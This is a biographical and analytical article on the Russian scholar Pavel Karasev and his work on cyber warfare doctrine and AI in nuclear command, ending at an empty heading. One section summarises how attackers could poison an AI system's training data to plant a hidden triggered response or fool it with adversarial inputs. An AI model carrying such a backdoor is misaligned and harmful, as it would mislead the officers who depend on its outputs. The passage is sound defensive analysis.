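# Pavel Karasev: career and research on international information security

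## Education, posts and field of study

Pavel Aleksandrovich Karasev is a Russian political scientist who studies how states use information technology against one another, in peace and war, and what rules might restrain them. Russian diplomats and academics call this field international information security. It covers protecting states from hostile uses of information and communication technology (ICT), including attacks on power grid computers and attempts to influence public opinion. Since at least 2020, Karasev has also written about artificial intelligence, chiefly about how armed forces may use it in weapons and in the systems that control nuclear missiles. He has held posts in Moscow at Lomonosov Moscow State University and the Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), which belongs to the Russian Academy of Sciences.

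### Career

The earliest dated evidence is *Кибероборона России и США* ("Cyber defence of Russia and the US: a comparative analysis of concepts"), a three-page paper for Lomonosov 2013, a conference at Moscow State University. Karasev (2013) signed it as a postgraduate of the university's Faculty of World Politics. By 2022 he was a candidate of political sciences. The candidate's degree is the first of Russia's two research degrees, below Doctor of Sciences, and English texts usually translate it as PhD. According to a note in HSE University's staff profile *Marina Glaser*, it is at level 8 of the international classification of education, the level of a Western doctorate. The title, year and supervisor of Karasev's dissertation remain unconfirmed, so the degree can only be dated to between 2013 and 2022.

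Karasev had joined IMEMO by September 2020, when *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (Karasev, 2020) listed him as a senior researcher, a middle rank in Russian institutes, below leading and chief researcher. The article lists no university post, but it includes his author identifier from ИСТИНА (ISTINA), a research database that Moscow State University hosts, so he may still have had ties to the university.

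Two years later, Karasev (2022) himself listed two affiliations in *Эволюция национальных подходов к ведению кибервойны* ("Evolution of National Approaches to Cyber Warfare"). He gave his position as senior researcher at IMEMO and also named the Center for Information Security Issues at the university's Faculty of Computational Mathematics and Cybernetics. The journal accepted the article on 1 June 2022.

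The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a foreign policy think tank in Moscow, describes him differently. In September 2024 RIAC's online directory *Experts* listed him as a research fellow of the "MSU Institute of Information Security Issues", with the label "RIAC Expert". In May 2026 RIAC's *Authors* still listed the university post, but without the label. The missing label may not be significant, because other people lost theirs too, including the journalist Tatyana Kanunnikova.

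Neither listing mentions IMEMO, but Karasev's own signature from 2022 is better evidence on that point than a directory entry of unknown age. RIAC does update some entries. It listed Alexey Kupriyanov as a senior research fellow at IMEMO in 2024 and as head of one of its centers in 2026. It has left others unchanged, and Karasev's may be old. The conflict between "Institute" and "Center" is probably smaller than it looks. Moscow State University has staff at a "Центр ИПИБ" in its cybernetics faculty, and ИПИБ is the Russian abbreviation for the Institute of Information Security Issues. The institute therefore seems to survive as a faculty center, in which case RIAC and Karasev are naming the same workplace.

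His position in 2026 is less certain. At IMEMO, he would most naturally belong to the Center for International Security, which has an information security unit under the political scientist Natalia Romashkina. But in May 2026 the staff list of IMEMO's *Group of Information Security Problems* included only Romashkina and Victor Mizin. Karasev was also not among the five people listed in the Center's *Section for Non-Proliferation and Arms Limitation*. He may work elsewhere in the institute, or he may have left. His membership of the Center is unconfirmed, and June 2022 is the last firm date for both his IMEMO post and his work at the university center.

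### The institutions and the Russian state

IMEMO dates from 1956. It succeeded an Institute of World Economy and Politics that existed from 1925 to 1948 under the academician E. S. Varga, according to Math-Net.Ru's *Institute of World Economy and International Relations RAS, Russia*. Its researchers work on economics, politics and military strategy. The institute also writes a regular supplement to the Russian edition of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, and IMEMO's *Russia* (2019) is one volume of that supplement. The institute is named after Yevgeny Primakov, a former director who later became foreign minister and prime minister.

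At least two senior figures at IMEMO advise the Russian government. Alexey Arbatov, who heads its Center for International Security, sits on the Foreign Ministry's research council and was once deputy chairman of the Defense Committee in the State Duma, the lower house of parliament, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Alexey Arbatov*. Belgrade Forum's *Vladimir Baranovsky* lists its subject as a member of expert councils of the Foreign Ministry and of the Security Council, which coordinates Russian security policy. Such advisers can have other affiliations, as Arbatov entered the Duma from the liberal party Yabloko and has served on SIPRI's governing board. The roles of these two senior colleagues do not show that Karasev advises anyone.

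The university institute works nearer to the technical side of the subject. Moscow State University's staff list shows that one of the leading researchers at the faculty center is a corresponding member of the Academy of Cryptography of the Russian Federation, a state body, so the links extend to the security establishment as well as to diplomacy. Yet the institute's best-documented project was with a US think tank, the EastWest Institute. Between 2011 and 2013 the two agreed on a shared vocabulary for conflict in computer networks and published it in two volumes. They defined "cyberwar", for example, as the highest degree of cyber conflict between states, in which states attack each other's cyber infrastructure as part of a military campaign, with or without a formal declaration. Karasev, whose own institute helped produce the volumes, calls them methodologically strong. They were a real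 achievement, since the UN's expert reports on the subject contained no agreed terms.

RIAC is the closest of the three to the state by origin. President Dmitry Medvedev ordered its creation in 2010, and the Foreign Ministry was one of the founders. It publishes analysis and brings together officials, academics and business people. Its members include serving officials such as Sergei Kislyak, a member of the upper house of parliament, and Denis Alipov, ambassador to India. RIAC distinguishes members from experts, and Karasev has appeared only as an expert. Inclusion in the directory implies very little by itself. In 2024 RIAC also listed a former chairman of India's space agency and Michael Kofman, an analyst at the American research organization CNA.

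### Publications

Five dated works, a selection of his research, span 2013 to 2022. He did not necessarily stop publishing in 2022.

| Year | Work, with its title in English | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Karasev, "Cyber defence of Russia and the US: a comparative analysis of concepts" | Papers of the Lomonosov 2013 conference, world politics section |
| 2018 | "Militarization of Cyberspace" | *Security and Arms Control 2017–2018*, an IMEMO volume that Alexey Arbatov and Natalia Bubnova edited, pp. 247–259 |
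| 2020 | Karasev, "Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability" | *Russia in Global Affairs*, vol. 18, no. 3, pp. 24–52 |
| 2021 | "US Foreign Policy in Cyberspace under J. Biden: First Steps" | *Vestnik uchenykh-mezhdunarodnikov*, an electronic journal, vol. 2, no. 16, pp. 21–30 |
| 2022 | Karasev, "Evolution of National Approaches to Cyber Warfare" | *Journal of International Analytics*, vol. 13, no. 2, pp. 79–94 |

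Four of the five articles concern how states arm themselves for conflict in computer networks, with the United States as the main case. IMEMO's catalogue entry for *Evolution of National Approaches to Cyber Warfare* also gives the details of the 2021 article. The 2020 article is about artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons, and is the only one of the five in English. According to ИСТИНА, *Russia in Global Affairs* publishes only in English, translating where necessary, and its purpose is to bring scholars and policymakers from different countries into conversation. Karasev acknowledges that a grant from the Russian Science Foundation, a state funder of research, supported the work.

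It is unconfirmed whether he also contributed to the SIPRI supplements. The 2018 chapter appeared in a different volume with two of the same editors, Arbatov and Bubnova.

### The concepts behind the work

Karasev usually writes "ICT environment" where a Western author would write "cyberspace". He means the networks, devices, software and data of information technology taken together. He came to prefer the term over time, as the 2013 paper mostly uses "cyberspace" and "information space". It also matches official usage, since Russian strategic planning documents avoid words beginning with "cyber-". Karasev does not avoid such words strictly, and the article in which he describes this official usage has "cyberwar" in its title.

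Unlike land, sea or air, the environment is man-made, and its design lets an operator act across borders and conceal their identity. A government under attack therefore struggles with attribution (establishing who did it), especially when it has to act quickly. Karasev adds that the components of a cyber weapon are easy to obtain, citing the example of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws for which no defence yet exists.

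Countries define security in this environment differently. The United States and other Western countries speak of cybersecurity, the protection of systems, networks and data. Russia, China and a number of other states speak of information security, which also covers what Karasev calls "information-humanitarian" threats, meaning deliberate harmful influence on the consciousness of individuals and societies. He sets out two definitions that show the difference. Germany's 2016 cybersecurity strategy defines a cyberattack as an action through cyberspace that aims to breach the security of one or more information systems. The 2009 agreement of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a grouping that includes Russia and China, defines information war much more broadly, to include damaging information systems, undermining a country's political, economic and social systems, and psychologically manipulating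 its population on a mass scale to destabilize the state.

The two approaches have moved closer on paper. The French defence ministry counts disinformation among cyberattacks, and Britain's 2022 cyber strategy describes offensive operations that may seek a "cognitive effect", meaning an effect on what people think or perceive. Karasev concludes that the two camps largely agree about the threats and that cooperation failed because they disagreed about how to respond. This conclusion seems too generous to the wider concept. If harmful influence on minds counts as a security threat, a government can put foreign journalism or political criticism in the same category as an attack on a power station. States that object to this disagree about what a threat is. Karasev does not address this problem in the 2022 article.

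His other key concept, strategic stability, comes from nuclear strategy. He uses it to mean a relation between nuclear powers in which neither has an incentive to strike first. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on this understanding in a joint statement in Washington on 1 June 1990. Stability in this sense depends on whether each side's weapons can survive an attack. If one side could destroy nearly all of the other's missiles in a surprise strike, it would be tempted to do so in a crisis, and the other side, knowing this, would be tempted to fire its missiles before it lost them. Both temptations fade if enough missiles would survive to answer with a devastating blow. Submarines at sea are stabilizing because their missiles are likely to survive, and anything that helps an enemy find the submarines weakens that effect.

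Some governments now want a broader concept of strategic stability. In June 2016 Russia and China issued a joint statement on "global strategic stability", which extends the term beyond nuclear forces to the general condition of international security. Other proposals would drop the old concept altogether. Karasev notes these efforts but holds that the 1990 core is still relevant, and he bases his analysis on it. The practical advantage of this narrow definition is that it can be used to test whether a new technology makes a nuclear first strike more or less attractive. It is hard to see an equivalent test for the state of international security as a whole.

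Karasev distinguishes three postures a country may adopt for using its nuclear weapons. It may plan to strike first, to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survives (a delayed second strike), or to fire its missiles after detecting an incoming attack but before the warheads land (launch on warning). According to Karasev, Russia has adopted launch on warning. This posture keeps missiles in fixed silos from being destroyed on the ground, but it leaves little time. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and people have only part of that time to decide whether the warning is genuine. They depend on nuclear command and control, the chain of sensors, computers, communication links and officers through which a state detects an attack and orders a response. A false alarm anywhere in that chain could lead a government to start a nuclear war in response to an attack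 that never happened.

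## AI, cyberattacks and nuclear stability

Karasev's fullest known treatment of AI is his 2020 article "Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability" in *Russia in Global Affairs*. He asks whether AI and cyberattacks increase or reduce the temptation to launch a nuclear first strike. The answer depends partly on whether "strategic stability" is defined narrowly, in nuclear terms, or more broadly, as Russia and China prefer.

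In the Russia-China statement of June 2016, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping set out what the broader meaning would require. States would have to obey the UN Charter and stay out of one another's domestic affairs. They would also keep no more forces than national security requires and avoid weapons programmes and alliances that others might find threatening. The two presidents complained about missile defence, long-range precision weapons and the prospect of weapons in space, but did not mention AI or computer networks. The *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is mostly about missiles, missile defence and alliances, but one sentence calls for more cooperation on military AI.

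The wider concept has therefore added little to the study of AI, and Karasev works with the narrow one. He finds official thinking on new technologies too general to be much help. In the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, for instance, the US government warned of growing threats in space and cyberspace to nuclear command. A 2013 Russian policy document describes information weapons as a danger to strategic stability. Karasev cannot tell whether either government had AI in mind.

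### Early warning and hidden submarines

No government had written AI into its nuclear doctrine when Karasev was working on the article, so he infers intentions from other plans. The 2018 review included proposals to improve attack warning, attack assessment and the technology that supports decisions. Karasev reads it alongside the Pentagon's AI strategy from the same year, which called for using AI to improve "situational awareness and decision-making". He has less evidence for Russia, whose 2019 national AI strategy does not cover military uses. He warns that there was "no serious evidence" yet that any of the proposed systems would work as well as their supporters expected.

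Karasev thinks such AI systems, if they worked, would benefit a country that, like Russia, plans to launch on warning. Software that analyses sensor data more accurately could expose more false alarms. Expert systems, which apply specialists' rules to a problem, could also process more information in the time available. He thinks this would reduce the risk of a mistaken launch "to a certain extent".

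AI's ability to find patterns in sensor data could also help an attacker locate targets. Karasev mentions a theory that autonomous sea drones could detect nuclear submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting. He also worries that a country attacked with AI-guided hypersonic precision weapons might decide to be the first to use nuclear weapons.

Karasev concludes that AI has "equally great potential" to strengthen or weaken stability. He measures neither effect, so his conclusion can only mean that either outcome is possible. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) similarly describes AI as improving warning and targeting but bringing new vulnerabilities that could lead to unintended nuclear escalation.

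The two effects could also make each other worse, a possibility Karasev does not discuss. A country that lost confidence in its submarines would depend more on its land-based missiles, and on firing them early. A false alarm would then be more dangerous, which would cancel some of the benefit of better warning software.

Karasev hopes for faster analysis, but he also quotes a warning about speed from Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, two German researchers on autonomous weapons. They accept that speed is an advantage in battle, but write that when strategic stability is at risk, "some remainder of human slowness is a good thing". The two views are compatible if the minutes saved by the software give decision-makers more time, but the benefit is lost if commanders use the speed to act sooner. Karasev does not say how a government could prevent that.

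### Weak and strong AI

The second part of the article is about AI systems that fail or are deceived by an enemy. Karasev begins by dividing AI into "weak" and "strong". Weak AI performs strictly defined tasks, such as recognising images or speech. It cannot set its own goals, has no self-awareness and may be unable to notice its mistakes. How well it works depends on how accurately specialists have modelled the problem and how much good data and computing power they have. Karasev does not define strong AI, but the contrast implies a system that sets its own goals and is self-aware.

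In 2020 Karasev wrote that all AI in practical use was weak, a description that is now dated. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose systems that can perform many kinds of tasks, including writing computer code and answering expert-level science questions. These systems are not narrow in Karasev's sense, but their breadth does not show that they are self-aware, so they fit neither of his categories well. His argument about nuclear weapons still holds, because it assumes only that AI will sometimes make mistakes its users do not expect. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still called AI capabilities "jagged", meaning that leading systems could do some very difficult things and fail at simpler ones.

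Karasev includes nuclear command and control among the military systems that may become more autonomous. He expects autonomy to reduce some errors, mainly human ones, but increase errors in how a system receives, processes and interprets data.

### How an attacker could deceive an AI system

An attacker can also cause such errors deliberately, sometimes without breaking into the computer that runs the AI. The attacker can corrupt the data from which the system learns. The system may then learn badly or acquire what Karasev calls a "cognitive bomb", a hidden response that a particular pattern in the data later triggers. An attacker can also give an already trained system data that exploits the known limits of its algorithms. Karasev refers to experiments in which tiny changes to a picture radically changed an image-recognition system's result. In one case he cites, researchers led a Google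 system to classify a rifle as a helicopter.

Ordinary cybersecurity is not enough against these methods, because the weakness lies in how the system interprets data. Karasev therefore proposes a new category, "cognitive attack weapons", which he defines as tools for influencing the adaptive algorithms, natural or artificial, that process and absorb information. He uses "natural algorithm" to mean the workings of a human mind.

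This definition puts doctored radar data and a propaganda campaign in the same class. That fits the broad Russian concept of information security but does not help much in analysing nuclear risk, because defences against propaganda and against false sensor data have little in common. The wording is also inconsistent, since Karasev describes the category as tools that affect consciousness, "both natural and artificial", shortly after denying that existing AI has any self-awareness.

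Karasev describes a "hybrid" attack in which the attacker breaks into a system and changes or replaces the data on its way to an operator. The operator misjudges the situation and takes the wrong action, although the equipment may seem to be working normally. Karasev considers attacks on decision-making especially dangerous when there is little time to check the information, as during a missile alert.

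### A worked example

AI can reduce the risk of a mistaken nuclear launch, but the danger of deception can offset this benefit. To illustrate the benefit with invented numbers that do not come from Karasev, suppose that a country's warning system produces ten false alarms a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a launch. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is 10 × 1/10,000, or 0.1%. An AI filter that removes nine of the ten alarms cuts the risk to 0.01%.

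Now suppose an attacker gets one fake alarm past the filter each year. The attacker has designed this alarm to look real, and officers have learned to trust whatever passes the filter, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a launch. That adds 0.1% to the annual risk, bringing the total to 0.11%, slightly higher than with no filter.

| Situation | Ordinary false alarms per year | Fake alarms per year | Yearly risk of a mistaken launch |
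|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no attacker | 10 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Filter, no attacker | 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Filter, one fake alarm a year | 1 | 1 | 0.11% |
| Filter, one fake alarm in ten years | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02% |
| No filter, one fake alarm a year | 10 | 1 | 0.2% |

The result depends on how often the attacker succeeds. Even if the old system had faced no fake alarms, the filter would reduce the total risk as long as fewer than nine got through every ten years.

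The filter's effect on risk also depends on whether it gave the attacker a new opportunity. The last row of the table assumes that the attacker could have deceived the old system just as easily, so the risk without the filter is 0.2%, and installing it nearly halves that risk. To show that AI makes nuclear command less safe, Karasev would need evidence that AI systems are easier to deceive than the people and older software they replace. He offers only a quotation from the arms control specialist Mark Fitzpatrick, who considers AI systems "especially vulnerable" to disinformation.

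The calculation leaves out the opposite mistake, in which the filter rejects a genuine warning. An enemy that believed it could cause that mistake would have a stronger incentive to strike first.

### Why isolation may not protect military systems

Karasev accepts that keeping nuclear systems off the internet used to offer considerable protection. Purpose-built military systems are harder to attack than systems made from commercial products, whose weaknesses are widely known. The military systems usually have a closed design and no connection to public networks, and many have parts so old that outsiders are unlikely to have added hidden functions to them.

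He thinks these advantages are disappearing, partly because armed forces are modernising. Russia's Defence Ministry had announced that its missile forces would switch completely to digital communications by 2020, and the United States was also replacing old command equipment. Repairs and upgrades can introduce new weaknesses, and isolation offers little protection against a person who already has access. Karasev's main example is Stuxnet, the malicious program that infected isolated nuclear facilities in Iran, possibly with an employee's help. He is also concerned about satellites, which Russia and the United States use to detect missile launches. The security company Symantec had identified attacks on systems that control satellites, and Karasev suspects that the attackers may have wanted to disrupt the spacecraft as well as to spy.

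Stuxnet proves that isolation can fail. It is much harder to judge how likely it is to fail in a nuclear command system, and Karasev acknowledges that secrecy limits the evidence. His best support is a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The office found critical vulnerabilities in almost all the major weapons programmes that underwent operational tests between 2012 and 2017. Officials told *The New York Times* that the affected programmes included a new missile submarine and a new intercontinental missile. But both were still in development, so the finding is only indirect evidence about command systems already in service.

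Karasev's British example is weaker. He writes that control systems on the Vanguard submarines, which carry Trident nuclear missiles, use a modified version of Windows XP, an old commercial operating system. One of his sources is a *Guardian* article whose headline is about an aircraft carrier. Another is a *UK Defence Journal* article titled "Despite CND Claims, Trident Doesn't Run on Windows XP" (CND is the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament). He cites the second article only for the official assurance that isolation protects submarines at sea. Other systems on board may well use Windows, but he should have told readers that the claim was disputed.

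Karasev also misreports the age of American systems, writing that those at the US Defense Department, including the ones that control intercontinental missiles, were on average 53 years old in 2016. He cites GAO's *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016), but GAO gives that age for a single system, the Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which dates from 1963. GAO had asked twelve agencies to list their three oldest systems. The Defense Department's were 53, 52 and 45 years old, so even those three averaged only 50 years.

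The error weakens his argument only slightly, because the 53-year-old system coordinates US nuclear forces and is the kind of system he has in mind. In 2016 it ran on a computer from the 1970s and used eight-inch floppy disks. Other details in the audit weaken his argument more. GAO notes that an old system may have newer parts. The Defense Department's 52-year-old system, a planning tool called Compass, ran on a 2008 Windows server with a commercial database from 2009. Karasev regards widely available products like these as easier to attack. GAO also considered age a security problem in itself, because manufacturers no longer supported some of the hardware and software.

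### A different view from IMEMO

Dmitry Stefanovich, a colleague of Karasev's at IMEMO, is less worried about intrusion. In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (2025), he describes nuclear command systems as "well-protected, including against cyber threats". He agrees with Karasev that no technology is strictly stabilizing or destabilizing, and that its effect depends on how a country uses it. He also expects AI to improve the analysis of data from early warning systems.

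Stefanovich gives no evidence for his confidence that command systems are protected. He also weakens the claim by noting that engineers first developed these systems before any space infrastructure existed, and that cyberattacks on satellites and their ground stations can cut off intelligence and communications. Karasev has the stronger argument because his cases, though indirect, show that attackers can reach isolated facilities and that modern weapons can contain serious flaws.

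The two also disagree about what people will learn from using AI. Stefanovich thinks the growing use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, is helping people better understand AI's limits. This is probably true of everyday errors, but it is less reassuring about the attacks that worry Karasev, because an enemy could keep a method of deception secret until a crisis, and defenders would have no earlier failures to learn from.

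Stefanovich gives rivals' reactions more attention than Karasev does, and is stronger on them. He argues that almost any new strategic system can look like an attempt to gain an advantage, whatever its owner intends. American missile defences, for example, prompted Russia to develop new ways of delivering nuclear weapons, and the United States then used these to justify developing its own arsenal. By Karasev's reasoning, better Russian warning software should make a mistaken launch less likely. But if the United States could not tell what the software did, it might treat the software as a threat and respond. Stefanovich therefore wants governments to be more open about how they use AI in early warning.

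### The evidence since 2020

Karasev admits that his assessment "can only be hypothetical", because there was no accumulated experience of new technologies in nuclear command. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) has since provided data on a related question: how leading AI models reason and what they decide in simulated nuclear crises. The simulations are relevant to AI as an adviser or decision-maker, but they do not test whether an enemy could deceive a warning system.

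The same paper cites survey research by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting a motive for automation that Karasev's article omits. They found that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people then have less control over whether to carry it out. A government might therefore see an advantage in giving up some human control, even if this made an accident more likely.

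The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, however, records commitments to human control from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia, for example, told the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that human judgement plays a "decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. The five have not agreed on definitions or on limits for AI tools. In *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*, the association calls keeping a human in the loop necessary but "woefully insufficient". The hybrid attack Karasev describes illustrates one of the gaps, since an officer with full authority over a launch may still order one because the data on the screen is false.

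## How states prepare for cyber war

Deceiving a missile warning system would take a trained organisation, and Karasev has studied for years how governments build them. His fullest account is the 2022 article "Evolution of National Approaches to Cyber Warfare". In it he reads strategies, military doctrines and ministers' statements in chronological order and tries to work out what each state would treat as a "red line". He uses the United States as the model case and asks how far others have followed it. He chose it because a Harvard research centre ranked it first in cyber power in 2020 and because it leads NATO, which then had 30 members.

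Karasev had already set out much of this outline in his 2013 conference paper. He argued that armed forces in the 1990s used information technology mainly to support ordinary fighting, by linking units and weapons through shared data, and that cyber operations then became a separate activity and moved from defence to offence. He treated Stuxnet's damage in Iran in 2010 as the first case of the virtual environment affecting the physical world.

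### The American sequence

Karasev's detailed account begins in 1996, when the US Defense Department issued a secret directive on information operations, which target an opponent's information and information systems. The directive covered peacetime as well as war, and he cites experts who think this is why the department kept the subject secret. In 2000 a Pentagon planning document set the goal of dominance in every environment, including information. A year later the department's defence review recognised cyberspace as a new field of conflict.

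Cyber Command followed in 2010. It runs cyber operations, protects military networks and coordinates cyber defence. Its commander also heads the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks into foreign networks. The two organisations share a base in Maryland. In 2011 the White House declared that the United States might answer a significant cyberattack by any available means, including military force. To suggest what "significant" means, Karasev cites a later presidential directive that mentions deaths, heavy material losses and serious economic damage.

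Karasev sees the sharpest change in the Defense Department's 2018 strategy, which introduced two concepts. "Persistent engagement" means contesting opponents' operations continuously, without waiting for a major attack. "Defend forward" means contesting them outside American networks, as close as possible to their source. He calls the combination aggressive confrontation that disregards the risk of escalation. The Trump administration also made Cyber Command more independent and removed slow approval procedures for offensive operations.

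Supporters say such operations send a signal and deter opponents. In a 2019 commentary for RIAC, Karasev replies that a signal sent by attacking civilian facilities can only lead to escalation. That is persuasive about power stations, but in another example from the same commentary, a cyber operation seems to have replaced violence. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump decided against a military strike, and Cyber Command reportedly attacked the computers of Iranian units instead.

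Karasev's evidence that the United States applies the new doctrine to Russia is a *New York Times* report by Sanger and Perlroth (2019), in which current and former officials said that American code was inside Russia's power grid. He calls the report unconfirmed, but he leaves out its background, so anyone who read only his account would think the United States had moved first. Sanger and Perlroth also mention years of US warnings that Russia had planted malware capable of sabotaging American power plants, pipelines and water supplies. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Energy Ministry Says Grid Is Safe, Despite Report on U.S. Cyberattacks* (2019), the American strategy was partly a response to reports of Russian hacking.

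Before his election, Joe Biden promised to review persistent engagement. In April 2021 his administration published a fact sheet on measures against Russia that neither endorsed nor softened Trump's policy. Karasev infers from this that Biden was willing to continue it. The evidence was thin, but the inference was sound, as the Defense Department kept "defend forward" in its 2023 strategy.

### NATO, France, Britain and Germany

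Karasev thinks NATO has followed the United States, a few years behind. In 2014 it declared that Article 5, its collective defence clause, applied to cyberspace. It recognised cyberspace as a field of military operations in 2016 and decided to set up a Cyber Operations Centre in 2017. By June 2021 its members had agreed that the cumulative effect of many malicious acts could in some circumstances amount to an armed attack. Among the European members, he concentrates on Britain, France and Germany, which together with the United States account for 86% of the alliance's defence spending.

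France announced a cyber command in December 2016, and its defence minister said that a cyberattack could be an act of war. A 2018 review separated cyber defence from cyber offence and allowed retaliation, by cyber or other means, if prevention, cooperation and negotiation failed. The French doctrine for offensive operations, published in 2019, requires commanders to manage the risks of escalation and of unforeseen damage to civilian infrastructure. That requirement complicates Karasev's claim that states raise the risk of escalation when they openly prioritise offensive operations, because a published doctrine can also set limits.

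Britain began forming its cyber forces between 2011 and 2013 and confirmed in its 2016 strategy that it had offensive tools. Its electronic intelligence agency, GCHQ, searches for software flaws, discloses some and keeps others for intelligence work. The United States has a similar procedure. Karasev regards the undisclosed flaws as components of future weapons.

Germany's Cyber and Information Domain Command, created in 2016–2017, had 14,448 military and civilian staff in January 2022. This number is a poor measure of Germany's capacity to attack because, according to Karasev, the government formed the command from existing, scattered units, and its work includes securing the armed forces' own computer systems. When the command opened, Defence Minister Ursula von der Leyen said it could take offensive measures if an attack endangered the forces' readiness.

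None of the three had adopted persistent engagement in its pure form, though Karasev was not confident that this would last.

### Russian doctrine and Russian conduct

In 2011 Russia's Defence Ministry said it would give priority to negotiation and appeals to the UN Security Council, but claimed a right of self-defence, by any means consistent with international law, if a conflict in information space reached a crisis. The White House declared a similar position that year. In 2017 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, announced that Russia had formed information operations troops, whose tasks include counter-propaganda. Karasev concludes that Russia has followed the general trend in building forces, but that its doctrine does not make offensive operations a goal. He describes the new troops as an unavoidable response to other states' preparations.

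Karasev was franker in 2013, when he wrote that Russia was "forced" to develop its own cyber weapons because states would find it hard to agree on rules. As indirect evidence, he cited a Defence Ministry research competition that included ways of getting around antivirus programs and network defences. He thought this topic obviously implied action against a likely enemy's systems. The 2022 article contains no such evidence about Russian weapons.

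The main objection to the later article is that a government's doctrine may not describe what it does. For example, Karasev noted in the 2013 paper that in 2001 the Pentagon also called its activity in cyberspace mainly defensive. He applies his method unevenly, too, since he adds a press report of a secret operation to the official documents for the United States but relies on what officials have announced for Russia.

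Western governments have formally blamed Russia for several large operations, and Russian officials have denied them.

| Operation | Official accusation | Russian response |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of US Democratic Party emails, 2016 | US Department of Homeland Security and Office of the Director of National Intelligence, October 2016 | The Kremlin denied involvement |
| NotPetya, destructive malware that spread from Ukraine, 2017 | British and US governments, February 2018 | The Kremlin's spokesman called the accusation groundless |
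| SolarWinds, espionage through a company's software updates, discovered in 2020 | White House, April 2021 | The director of Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service denied it |
| Viasat, disruption of a satellite internet network, February 2022 | European Union, Britain and the United States, May 2022 | Russian officials routinely deny that Russia carries out cyberattacks |

The United States responded to the email theft by imposing sanctions and expelling 35 Russian diplomats. BuzzFeed News' *The New Handbook For Cyberwar Is Being Written By Russia* describes this response as minor.

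Karasev knew of some of these cases. His 2018 commentary on American strategy mentions that NotPetya cost the shipping company Maersk $300 million, but not that the British and American governments had blamed the Russian military for the attack months earlier. He also searches for signs of Biden's policy in the April 2021 fact sheet, in which the White House blamed Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service for the SolarWinds hack.

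The Viasat attack matters most because it came closest to cyberwar as Karasev's university institute had helped to define it. It began about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The British government believed the main target was the Ukrainian military, though the attack also affected wind farms and internet users in central Europe. Karasev submitted his article on 11 March and revised it by 31 May, three weeks after the official accusations, but it does not mention the attack. A Russian law of March 2022 made "false information" about the armed forces punishable by long prison terms, which may explain his silence about Viasat but not about NotPetya.

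Moscow's usual reply is that such accusations are political. Sebekin (2023), a researcher at Irkutsk State University, writes in *The System of International Information Security under Political Turbulence* that the Russian Foreign Ministry accused Microsoft of carrying out an order from the Pentagon after the company published a report in June 2022 on alleged cyber operations against Ukraine. Accusations by rival governments are not proof, but they are at least as good as a newspaper report with anonymous sources, a kind of evidence that Karasev accepts, with reservations, against the United States. If he had treated both countries alike, he could still have written that Russian doctrine was defensive, but he would have had to add that the doctrine might be a poor guide to Russian behaviour.

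### Why cyberattacks have not led to war

Russia's national centre for computer incidents counted 2.4 billion attacks on the country's critical information infrastructure in 2017 and 4 billion in 2018. Most of these were probably automated probes, but serious attacks are also common, and Karasev asks why none had caused significant military escalation by 2022.

The first of his two reasons is slow attribution. At a briefing in 2019, a Russian official said that attacks on Russia typically passed through control centres in the European Union or the United States, which shows where the machines were but not who was using them. A government cannot retaliate against an attacker it has not identified. In the same passage, however, Karasev writes that slow attribution raises the risk of retaliating against the wrong country, especially if the response is automatic.

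He therefore treats the same fact as both a restraint and a danger, but does not say when each applies. The two claims are compatible, because delay calms a crisis if leaders are willing to wait for an investigation and becomes dangerous if they feel they must act before it ends.

Karasev's other reason is deterrence, since the main powers have announced what kinds of damage they would not tolerate. This is hard to reconcile with the first reason, because a threat of retaliation has little effect if the victim cannot identify the attacker. Oleg Shakirov (2020), writing in the same journal on Russian and US approaches to deterrence, also finds it problematic to apply the Cold War concept directly to cyberspace.

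A simpler explanation may be that cyberattacks are not very good weapons. Maschmeyer observes in the journal *International Security* that cyberwars "failed to manifest in practice", and cites Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who call cyber operations "imperfect tools of escalation". The war in Ukraine has given this view some support. Sebekin concludes from its first year that conventional weapons dominate the battlefield and that, in the near future, states will not expect cyberattacks to produce strategic effects there. If this explanation is right, Karasev overestimates how much the difficulty of attribution has kept the peace.

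Besides the lack of binding rules, Karasev worries about a belief in some military circles that cyber weapons make it easier to obey humanitarian law, which requires armed forces to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. Drawing on his 2018 chapter on the militarization of cyberspace, he answers that nobody can guarantee this. Stuxnet, for example, spread far beyond its target, though it is an imperfect example because its designers limited its destructive part to particular industrial equipment, and most of the computers it reached suffered little harm. *The Applicability of International Humanitarian Law to Cyber Operations* also notes that there are still no settled criteria for deciding when a cyber operation counts as an "attack".

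Karasev considers intent the most serious danger, because some states now have the doctrine, the forces and the will to use them despite the risks. He cites John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, who said in June 2019 that the United States wanted to tell Russia and others "you will pay the price" for cyber operations against it.

### Accusations without agreed proof

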